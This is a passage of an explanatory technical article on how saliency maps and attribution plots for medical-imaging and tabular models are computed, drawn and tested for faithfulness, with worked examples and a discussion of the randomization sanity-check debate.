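# Saliency maps and data-pattern plots as explanations for expert decision-makers, and their limits

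## What the pictures are and how experts use them

Saliency maps and data-pattern plots are pictures meant to explain the predictions of machine-learning models to the people who act on them. A saliency map colours each part of a single input, such as an X-ray, by how much the model's output supposedly depends on it. A data-pattern plot shows how predictions change with one or two features, or shows where the data are noisy. The readers are usually experts in their own field, such as radiologists, other physicians or fraud analysts, who did not build the model.

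Suppose a 63-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough, and a radiologist opens his chest X-ray. A model has given the image a pneumonia score of 85 out of 100 and produced a heatmap (the usual way of drawing a saliency map) with a red hot spot over the upper part of the right lung. The radiologist has to write a report based on the image, the score, the heatmap and the cough. The patient comes from an experiment described in *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), though the simulated tool in that experiment drew a box instead of a heatmap. The physicians could accept, modify or reject the tool's advice, some of which was wrong.

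*Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules* describes a hospital that has run a commercial program, Lunit INSIGHT, on every chest X-ray since March 2021. The program attaches its result to the original image as a second file and draws a map only when the score passes 15 out of 100. So when the program finds nothing, the physician gets no map showing what the negative result depended on.

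### Models, features and scores

A model in this sense is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the example of predicting a person's salary from age and years of schooling. Age and schooling are the features, the salary figure is the prediction, and the adjustable numbers are the parameters. Training means finding parameter values that fit past examples. With invented numbers, the result might be:

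predicted salary = 20,000 + 500 × age + 2,000 × years of schooling

Readers can understand this model without a picture. Image models follow the same principle, but they have so many parameters that reading them doesn't help. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a model of the same name on a public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 pixels in total, and outputs a probability of pneumonia together with a heatmap. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet to test it at other hospitals. Their network had 6,963,081 parameters.

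The features differ in kind as well as in number. Bau (2024) points out in *Salience Maps* that a variable like age or heart rate means something by itself, unlike a pixel. This is much of the reason there are two families of pictures. A curve of predicted risk against heart rate is informative, but one against the brightness of a single pixel would be useless. A pixel does have a place in the image, so the natural thing to draw is a map.

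The score beside the X-ray also needs care, because products use different cut-offs. Classifiers, the models that sort cases into categories, usually produce a confidence score and then apply a cut-off to it. Lunit INSIGHT scores each finding from 0 to 100 and counts it as positive above 15. Another product, hChestXR, uses a scale of 1 to 100 with the manufacturer's cut-off at 50, according to *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*. A score of 30 is therefore positive in Lunit INSIGHT but negative in hChestXR.

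The best cut-off also depends on the patients. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) ran Lunit INSIGHT, a program developed for adults, on 958 X-rays of children aged 2 to 14. At the adult cut-off, the program flagged 309 X-rays, of which 175 had a relevant finding. The cut-off that best balanced missed findings against false alarms in these children was 44.5. Based on the percentages they reported, it would have reduced false alarms from 134 to about 58 but missed 15 more children with a finding. They chose the new cut-off on the same children they tested it on, so the gain in other children is probably smaller. A confidence score is a position on one product's scale, and it must be compared with outcomes before it can be read as a patient's chance of being ill.

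### One case or the whole model

A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global one describes how the model behaves across all cases. Saliency maps are local. In the simplest method of making one, which Bau describes, Zeiler and Fergus slid a small grey square across a photograph and recorded how far the model's score fell at each position. For a photograph that the model classed as a Pomeranian, the score depended very strongly on the dog's face. The resulting heatmap applies only to that photograph, so a different photograph of a Pomeranian would need its own map.

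The numbers behind a map are attributions, one for each pixel or feature. In the salary model, suppose the average person in the data is 40 years old, has 13 years of schooling and gets a prediction of 66,000, while a person of 50 with 12 years of schooling gets 69,000. With the average person as the baseline, age has an attribution of +5,000 and schooling −2,000, which add up to the difference of 3,000 between the predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from its features. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that these contributions alone are not enough to work out what the model would output for a different input.

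The partial dependence plot is a standard data-pattern plot. It is global, meaning that it shows the model's general behaviour. To draw one for age, an analyst sets everyone's age to 20 and averages the model's predictions, then does the same for 21, 22 and so on. For the salary model, the result is a straight line from 56,000 at age 20 to 76,000 at age 60. A more flexible model could produce a curve that flattens or turns down. A fraud analyst might see a plot with the transaction amount on the horizontal axis and the average predicted probability of fraud on the vertical axis. This plot does not explain why one particular transaction got a high score.

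The meaning of "global" explanation varies. In the physicians' experiment, the term referred to a display of similar X-rays from earlier cases, which is neither a saliency map nor a description of the whole model.

### The model or the data

It is harder to tell whether a plot describes the model or the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed the difference in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using health survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model that used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years, and deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). Then they plotted attributions for everyone in the data. Each dot is a person, and its horizontal position is the attribution of one feature for that person.

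The attributions are Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a total fairly among contributors. One version of the calculation breaks the statistical links between features, and BMI gets zero for every person because the model has no parameter for it. The second version keeps the links, and BMI gets a visible share of the credit because it is correlated with features that the model does use. Neither plot contains a mistake, but the axes and dots look the same in both, and a physician who saw only the second plot would naturally conclude that the model uses BMI.

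Which version is better depends on the reader's goal, as Chen and colleagues also tested. For loan applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk of default, attributions that described the model identified far more effective changes. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, attributions that described the data recovered more of those genes from a sparse model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) takes the data-based approach further, with a method that estimates attributions from data and predictions alone, without querying the model.

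### Three uses

Experts use these pictures to decide a single case, to check a model before anyone relies on it, and to learn about the data.

In a single case, the usual hope is that the reader will notice when the model depends on the wrong part of the image. For example, physicians insert chest tubes to treat a collapsed lung, and Zech and colleagues point out that the tubes often appear in the NIH X-rays that carry that diagnosis, so a model may learn to detect the tube. If the heatmap for "collapsed lung" covers only the tube, the radiologist has a reason to discount the score. Radiologists may have many errors to catch, since *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found that 47% to 66% of its two models' positive calls were false, depending on the model and the hospital. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify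 black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that some clinical practices already use saliency maps for quality assurance.

Someone who checks a model before use has different needs, because they have many cases to look through, more time, and no patient waiting. *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a tutorial by the Google research team PAIR, compares two classifiers of cats and dogs that perform about equally well on 50 test images. One classifier's training data had a watermark in the corner of every cat picture. Covering that corner changes this classifier's prediction, and its saliency maps tend to highlight it. A reviewer who saw this would reject the model without having to judge any single photograph.

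People can learn something worthwhile about data from a model they have no use for. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system that an X-ray came from, a task with no clinical purpose. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, and its heatmaps marked, among other things, a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The X-rays therefore contain clues to their hospital, which matters because pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking the pooled cases by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia (0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking).

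This third use encourages the most ambitious conclusions, but attributions do not support causal conclusions without further assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls confusing attribution with cause a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. In the mortality model of Chen and colleagues, higher systolic blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death. This describes the model correctly, but it does not justify raising anyone's blood pressure.

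### Four questions about any picture

Whether a picture is any good to an expert comes down to four questions:

1. Does the picture match what the model computed? (This is faithfulness.)
2. Does the model's pattern hold in the world, including at places that supplied no training data?
3. Does the expert read the picture correctly?
4. Does the expert's decision improve?

A picture can match the model even when the model's pattern does not hold, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) showed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks on the kind of data that published COVID-19 detectors had used: 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. The saliency maps often highlighted the laterality markers, which show the patient's left or right side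 and differed in style between the two sources.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the networks depended on these markers by swapping them between positive and negative images. A marker in the style common among the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Both effects were larger than those of swapping random patches of the same size. The maps were therefore faithful about the markers, but a marker's style has nothing to do with the disease. When the team tested the networks on X-rays from a Spanish hospital system, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The markers were a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that fail elsewhere. Testing at another hospital will not catch every shortcut, because some, such as the patient's position in the image, can carry over between hospitals.

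People can misread a saliency map even when nobody disputes the map itself. One model in Google PAIR's tutorial classified animals by their colour, and its saliency maps highlighted the face and body. A viewer would think the model was behaving sensibly, because the map shows where the important pixels are but doesn't show which property of those pixels mattered.

A convincing picture can make an expert's decisions worse. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of a model's wrong advice creates undeserved trust. The expert then over-relies on the model and accepts the wrong advice.

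These questions call for different kinds of evidence. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* separates computational tests, simplified experiments with lay people, and studies in which experts perform real tasks. Computational tests can assess much of an explanation's faithfulness, and data from new sites can show whether a pattern holds. Finding out how people read a picture and what they then decide requires studies with people. Studies with experts take considerable resources, so many evaluations use lay participants or simplified tasks instead.

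Most of the evidence concerns classifiers of medical images and tabular data. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies. Heatmaps were the dominant method for images, while studies of diagnosis and rehabilitation mostly used SHAP and LIME, which assign attributions to named features. Relatively few of the studies measured faithfulness systematically, and none did in a review of bone-disease models, *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis*. Results from chest X-rays may carry over poorly to fraud detection, where the features have names and the people behind the cases can change their behaviour to avoid being flagged.

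## How a saliency map is computed and drawn

Software makes a saliency map by computing the attributions and then turning them into colours. Both steps involve choices that a radiologist can't see in the finished picture.

Seven methods are common: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. In the formulas below, x is the input, xᵢ is one of its pixels or features, and f(x) is the model's score for one class, such as pneumonia. f(x) is usually the raw score, before the model converts it to a probability.

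A function with two features is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a function of two features to show what some methods miss. The function's output, f, is the sum of the features x₁ and x₂, capped at 1. Suppose f is a pneumonia score and the features stand for two cloudy patches on an X-ray, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The baseline is (0, 0), an X-ray with neither patch. At (1, 1), both patches are present and the score is 1, but either patch alone would have given the same score.

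### Gradient and SmoothGrad

The gradient of f consists of the derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one is the rate at which the score changes when pixel i changes very slightly and all the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified drawing these numbers by comparison with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image x⁰ a linear function approximates it:

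f(x) ≈ f(x⁰) + Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ), where wᵢ is ∂f/∂xᵢ at x⁰

The map shows the absolute value of wᵢ at each pixel. It takes little computation, because one run of the model and one backward pass (the procedure that also computes derivatives during training) give the derivatives for all pixels.

A derivative is a rate of change, so ranking features by their derivatives can give a different order from ranking them by their contributions. In the salary model from the previous section, the derivatives are 500 per year of age and 2,000 per year of schooling, so schooling is four times as important by this measure. But for the 50-year-old with 12 years of schooling, age moved the prediction 5,000 away from the average person's, while schooling moved it only 2,000.

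In the two-patch example, the score is flat around (1, 1), which researchers call saturation. Making either patch slightly fainter leaves the sum well above the cap, so both derivatives are 0.

Gradient maps also tend to be speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the derivatives at a single pixel while changing a photograph so little that a person would see no difference. The derivatives fluctuated sharply, although the model classified every version correctly. Their remedy was to average the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

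SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), for k = 1 to n

Here ∇f is the gradient, n is the number of copies, and εₖ is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A σ of 10% to 20% of the range from the darkest to the brightest pixel gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies changed them little. Fifty copies take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with, so the cleaner look is not yet evidence that the maps are more faithful.

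Software can average the derivatives with their signs, as Smilkov and colleagues did, or their absolute values, as in the SmoothGrad formula in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. If a pixel's derivative is +2 in one copy and −2 in another, the average is 0 with signs and 2 without them. Only the signed average is the exact gradient of some function, which is a blurred version of the model. Noise can push pixels below black or above white, to values that no real image contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies this as a source of extra noise in the averaged map and puts its share as high as 12.62%.

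The choice of σ matters in the two-patch example too. SmoothGrad gives a non-zero result only when the noise brings the sum below 1. With σ at 0.2, this happens in about 2 of 10,000 copies, so each patch gets a score of 0.0002. With σ at 0.5, each gets 0.08.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting gradients along the way from a baseline to the image:

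IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline is x′, and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.3, every pixel is 30% of the way from its baseline value to its real one, so with a black baseline the image brightens as α increases. The integral averages pixel i's derivative over all these intermediate images, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the pixel's real value minus its baseline value.

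In the two-patch example, the intermediate points are (α, α) and the score is min(1, 2α). Each derivative is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Each patch's value changes by 1, so each patch gets 0.5.

The two attributions add up to 1, the difference between the score at (1, 1) and the score at the baseline. Attributions from integrated gradients always add up to this difference, a property called completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which says that the rates of change along a path add up to the total change between its ends.

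A computer replaces the integral with a sum over small steps, each of which requires computing one gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact result, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the difference in score, and to use more steps if they don't.

The result depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* illustrates this with the function x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5, but with a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because only x₂ has changed. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and scores near zero, and they use a black image for photographs. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

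A black baseline is awkward for chest X-rays. Air appears dark on them, and a radiologist who suspects a collapsed lung looks for air in the space around the lung. With this baseline, a completely black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its attribution is 0 however much the model depends on it.

### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus, whose grey square the previous section described, introduced it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The attribution of a patch p is the drop in the score when something neutral covers it:

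φₚ = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

The model has to run again for every position of the square. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 16-pixel square has 196 positions if they don't overlap, and 43,681 if it moves one pixel at a time. But occlusion works on a commercial product that gives users only its score, and it directly measures how that score changes when part of the image is missing. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, point out that gradient maps have neither advantage.

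But in the two-patch example, occlusion gives 0 to both patches, because covering one leaves the other, which is enough to keep the score at 1. The same thing can happen on real images. In Google PAIR's tutorial, occlusion with large squares revealed that a classifier depended on a watermark, but the watermark disappeared from the map when the squares were smaller, because each square covered only part of it and the rest was enough for the model.

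Covering several patches together would solve this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An image divided into 64 regions has 2,016 pairs, before counting larger groups. One compromise is a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. Gu and colleagues note that the number of model runs this takes grows with the square of the number of regions. For 64 regions, that is about 2,080 runs. The search can still miss the best small group, because a region may be useful only in combination with others.

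LIME covers random combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the results. A list z records which regions are visible, with zᵢ = 1 for visible and 0 for covered, and x_z is the image that results. LIME then looks for the linear function g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ_z π(z) × (f(x_z) − g(z))²

The weight π(z) is larger for images closer to the original. LIME usually adds a penalty that keeps the number of regions in g small. Each φᵢ is the attribution of one region. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 covered versions of an X-ray for each explanation.

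The two-patch example has only four versions, so the fit without the penalty is easy to work out. Suppose each covered patch multiplies a version's weight by a factor a. Both patches then get a/(1 + a). If a is 1, all versions count equally and each patch gets 0.5. Each gets 0.33 if a is 0.5, and 0.09 if a is 0.1. So LIME can give each patch here any value between 0 and 0.5, depending on a setting that the finished map doesn't show.

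SHAP is a family of methods for computing Shapley values, the fair shares from game theory that appeared in the previous section. Imagine the features arriving one at a time, in random order, with every feature at its baseline until it arrives. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the score when it arrives:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

In this formula, d is the number of features, S is any group of features that doesn't contain i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S have arrived. The factorials give the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

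Two patches can be added in two orders. Whichever comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each patch comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5.

The exact calculation needs the score for every possible group, which means 1,048,576 groups for 20 features. For an image it is hopeless. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that a single ordering of the pixels in a 100-by-100 image takes 10,000 runs of the model. SHAP methods therefore take shortcuts:

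- KernelSHAP samples some of the groups and uses the same kind of regression as LIME. Its weights π(z) are chosen so that the regression over all groups would give the Shapley values.
- TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for models built from decision trees. These are common for tabular data, such as a bank's transaction records, so a fraud analyst's attributions may be exact where a radiologist's are estimates.
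- For X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues used a version based on gradients, with 50 random X-rays as baselines and 100 samples per explanation. Even so, the cost of LIME and SHAP led them to compute both for at most 500 X-rays per site.

### Why the answers differ

For the point (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the methods give each patch the following attribution:

| Method | Question it answers | Attribution of each patch |
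| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | How fast does the score change if this feature changes very slightly? | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | What is that rate on average over noisy copies of the input? | 0.0002 (σ = 0.2) |
| Occlusion | How far does the score fall if only this feature is removed? | 0 |
| LIME | What weight does this feature get in a linear model of partly covered inputs? | 0 to 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the rise from the baseline comes from this feature if all features rise together? | 0.5 |
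| Shapley value | How much does this feature add on average, over all orders of arrival? | 0.5 |

The gradient and occlusion values of 0 are correct, because a slight change in either patch doesn't affect the score and removing one patch leaves it at 1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are also correct, because the score rose from 0 to 1 and the two patches contributed equally to that rise.

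The mistakes come from assuming that a map measures something it doesn't. A radiologist who sees an occlusion map with nothing highlighted on either patch might conclude that the model used neither, even though the score depends only on those two patches. A radiologist who sees 0.5 on each patch might expect removing one to halve the score, but the score wouldn't change.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with the baseline (0, 0). On the straight path between these points, x₁ is the smaller of the two, so only x₁ affects the output and integrated gradients gives it the full score of 1. Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because changing either one alone from its baseline leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective",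 even though integrated gradients is their own method.

Two saliency maps of the same X-ray can differ even when neither contains an error and the model is working normally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share choices such as the baseline.

### Grad-CAM and the class score

Grad-CAM is computed from the internal values of a convolutional network, the standard kind of network for images. The network turns an image into a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, and each grid shows where a certain kind of pattern occurs. One network that Chapagai and colleagues trained turns a 320-by-320-pixel X-ray into 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 cells.

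Write Aₖ(u, v) for the value of grid k at row u and column v, z for the score of the class, and H and W for the grid's height and width in cells. Grad-CAM first gives each grid a weight, which is the average derivative of the score with respect to its cells. Then it adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u, v)

L(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v))

The map L answers the question of where the network found patterns that raise the score for this class. It needs one run of the model and a backward pass through the last part of the network, so it costs about as much as a plain gradient. The price is coarseness, since each cell summarises a whole region of the image. Bau notes that averaging the derivatives has no theoretical justification beyond the fact that it works well in practice. (The two-patch example has no grids, so Grad-CAM doesn't apply to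 it.)

In many networks the last steps are simple enough to show exactly what the map contains. The network averages each grid over all its cells, which is known as global average pooling, and then computes the score as a weighted sum of the averages:

z = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ Aₖ(u, v)

Here wₖ is the weight of grid k for this class and b is a constant, the bias. The class activation map applies the same weights to the grids without averaging them first:

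M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u, v)

Adding up M over all cells gives the same terms as the formula for z, in a different order and without the division by HW. Therefore:

Σᵤᵥ M(u, v) = HW × (z − b)

The average of the map's cells equals the score minus the bias. Grad-CAM adds no information in such a network, because the derivative of z with respect to every cell of grid k is wₖ/HW, so its map is M divided by HW, with the negative cells set to zero. Chapagai and colleagues compared the two calculations on eight X-rays and found a largest difference of about 0.000015, against a peak value of 31.25.

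With invented numbers, take a grid of only four cells with the values 6, 3, 1 and −2, and a bias of −1. The cells add up to 8 and average 2, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1, which is a probability of 73% under the usual conversion. Now suppose the 6 moves from a cell over the lung to a cell over a marker in the corner. The score is still exactly 1. (Grad-CAM would show the −2 as 0, so its visible cells overstate the total.)

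The map therefore shows the evidence already in the score, spread out over the image. As Chapagai and colleagues point out, it is not an independent measurement of the decision. A radiologist who takes a high pneumonia score as one reason to suspect pneumonia, and strong activation on the heatmap as another, has counted the same evidence twice.

The location is new information, since a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the 6 was over the lung or the marker. It could in principle help a reader catch errors, but whether it does has to be tested on real errors. The identity also holds only for networks that end this way. The other model in the same study, a vision transformer, has no such pooling step, so its Grad-CAM map doesn't add up to its score.

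### From numbers to colours

Smilkov and colleagues found the step from attributions to colours "surprisingly nuanced", with a large effect on the impression that a map gives.

A saliency map can show the sign of each gradient or only its absolute value. Smilkov and colleagues describe a ball that produces negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background. The ball matters equally in both photographs, so absolute values give a clearer picture. If handwritten digits are always white on black, a positive sign consistently indicates evidence for the class and is worth keeping. X-rays are probably closer to the digits, since dense tissue normally appears light.

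Dropping the signs of the attributions can hide how a model works. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that grades diabetic eye disease, and drew positive attributions in green and negative ones in red over a greyscale photograph of the retina. The edges of the lesions were green and their interiors red, which suggested to them that the model used the boundary of each lesion. A map of absolute values would have shown edges and interiors in the same colour.

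Colour images require another choice because each pixel has three attributions, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues combine the three into one signed number. If a pixel has the attributions +3, −3 and 0, the largest absolute value is 3 and the sum is 0, so the pixel could be among the brightest in one map and invisible in the other.

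Software must also enlarge Grad-CAM's grid to the size of the image. A 14 by 14 grid has only 196 values for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, so each cell covers 256 pixels. The software usually blends the colours gradually between cell centres, so the smooth outline of the red spot comes from the enlargement, not the model. If the X-ray covers a field 40 cm wide, each cell is almost 3 cm wide, and the map can't trace the edge of a 1 cm nodule.

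In a gradient map, a few pixels often have far larger values than the rest, and clipping limits their effect on the colour scale. If most values lie between 0 and 1 but one pixel has a value of 50, a scale that runs up to 50 leaves almost the whole map black. Smilkov and colleagues cap all values at the 99th percentile. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 500 or so then share the strongest colour, and the reader can't tell whether one of them had a value 50 times larger than another's.

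The next step can mislead the most. To use the full range of colours, software typically rescales each map by its own smallest and largest values:

colour value = (attribution − smallest) / (largest − smallest)

The strongest attribution in every image gets a colour value of 1, however weak it is. Suppose two X-rays both have a pneumonia probability of 0.90, and occlusion gives the following (invented) drops in that probability:

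| Covered area | Drop in X-ray A | Drop in X-ray B | Colour value in both maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper right lung | 0.40 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| Lower right lung | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Heart | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two heatmaps are identical, with a bright red spot over the upper right lung. In X-ray A, covering that area lowers the probability to 0.50. In X-ray B, covering it lowers the probability only to 0.896, a negligible change, and covering any other area has even less effect. A radiologist would naturally read both maps as strong evidence that the model depended on the upper right lung.

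The same thing happens with gradients if a developer uses the probability p instead of the raw score. The usual conversion from score to probability multiplies every derivative by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Rescaling removes this factor, so the map looks just as vivid when the probability hardly responds to any pixel.

A fixed scale for all images would prevent this and leave X-ray B's map almost blank. Printing the largest attribution next to the map would also help. Integrated gradients add up to a difference in score, a property called completeness, but rescaling them to colours discards it.

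Blue can mean different things on different saliency maps. A common heatmap scale runs from blue at the bottom to red at the top, so blue means little or no attribution. But when Smilkov and colleagues compared the maps for two classes in the same photograph, they used blue for negative values, grey for zero and red for positive ones. A reader used to one scale may misread the other, for example by taking a blue area as evidence against the disease when the model didn't depend on it.

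Finally, the software combines the colours with the image. A semi-transparent layer shows where the attributions lie, but it can also tint or hide the finding that the radiologist needs to inspect. The software can instead multiply the attributions by the brightness of the image, so that only the important parts remain visible. This gives sharp pictures, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that the sharpness may come from the original image. An edge between black and white in the original can appear in the result even when the attributions have no edge there.

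## Testing whether a saliency map reflects the model

A saliency map is faithful if it matches what the model computed, but there is rarely a known correct answer to compare it with. If developers knew which pixels a network with millions of parameters depended on, they wouldn't need the map. A radiologist can check whether the red spot covers the pneumonia, but this compares the map with the disease instead of the model. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, point out that a heatmap can overlap a lesion simply because of the structure of the image. A faithful map can also look wrong to the radiologist, for example when the model depends on a hospital's marker and the map highlights it.

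Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a convincing appearance is weak evidence that a saliency map reflects the model. They compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to the maps from several methods and even highlighted features that seemed relevant to the model's prediction. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the outline of the heart and probably the border of a dense patch in the lung. A radiologist who expects the model to use that border would think the image confirmed this.

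People can also deliberately make an explanation look harmless, so a reassuring map is weak evidence when it comes from someone who wants the model approved.

### Randomizing the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing a saliency method by replacing the model's parameters with random numbers and checking whether the map changes. A network's parameters hold everything it has learned, so the randomized network has the same architecture but has learned nothing. If the method produces nearly the same map for both networks, the map can't depend much on what the model learned.

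They reset the network in stages, starting with the layer closest to the output and working back towards the image. Inception v3, a network that classifies everyday photographs, took 17 stages. In a variant, they reset only one layer. Each time, they drew new maps for the same images and compared them with the original maps.

They measured the similarity of two maps with the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones. They calculated it both with the signs of the attributions and with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps, and a measure based on the directions of edges.

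In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If a saliency map of a CT scan looked the same whether the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain anything about the relation between scans and diagnoses.

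Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It works like the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each step back through the network, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. Its maps did not change, no matter how many layers the researchers reset. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

For integrated gradients, visual inspection and rank correlation gave different results. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognizable after several stages of randomization, but the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird remains visible because the formula multiplies the derivatives by each pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline and random derivatives, the result is the original image multiplied by noise, in which a person can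 still see a bird. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

### The dispute over the randomization test

The first objection came before the final paper, in response to a workshop version. That version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations, both visually and numerically. In a short reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent. They repeated the analysis on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and traced the numerical similarity to two choices.

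One choice was to include the black pixels in the correlation. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline these pixels have an attribution of zero for any network, so two maps agree on most of the image regardless of the networks. Sundararajan and Taly showed that even two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half of their positions. Without the black pixels, the correlation between the maps of the trained and random networks dropped to about 0.4, the same as when one image is multiplied by two different sets of random numbers.

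The other choice was to drop the signs of the attribution values. When the signs were kept, the correlation went to zero. The final paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports results with and without signs, and the two groups largely agree about integrated gradients. The attribution values depend on the model, but a heatmap of their absolute values hides much of that dependence. Sundararajan and Taly agree that researchers still need to study how viewers interpret the difference.

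Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A random network may respond mostly to the digit, which a correct map for the trained network should also show. The maps for the two networks then look alike even if the method is sound.

To separate the two, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew where the evidence was. One used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. The trained network was right about 77% of the time. In the examples they show, its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while maps from a random network covered both photographs. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, therefore passed this one, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld concluded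 that the test may be too weak to tell existing methods apart. But a few handmade tasks do not show that guided backpropagation is faithful on X-rays, where nobody has put the evidence in a known place.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem in the scoring. SSIM contains this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

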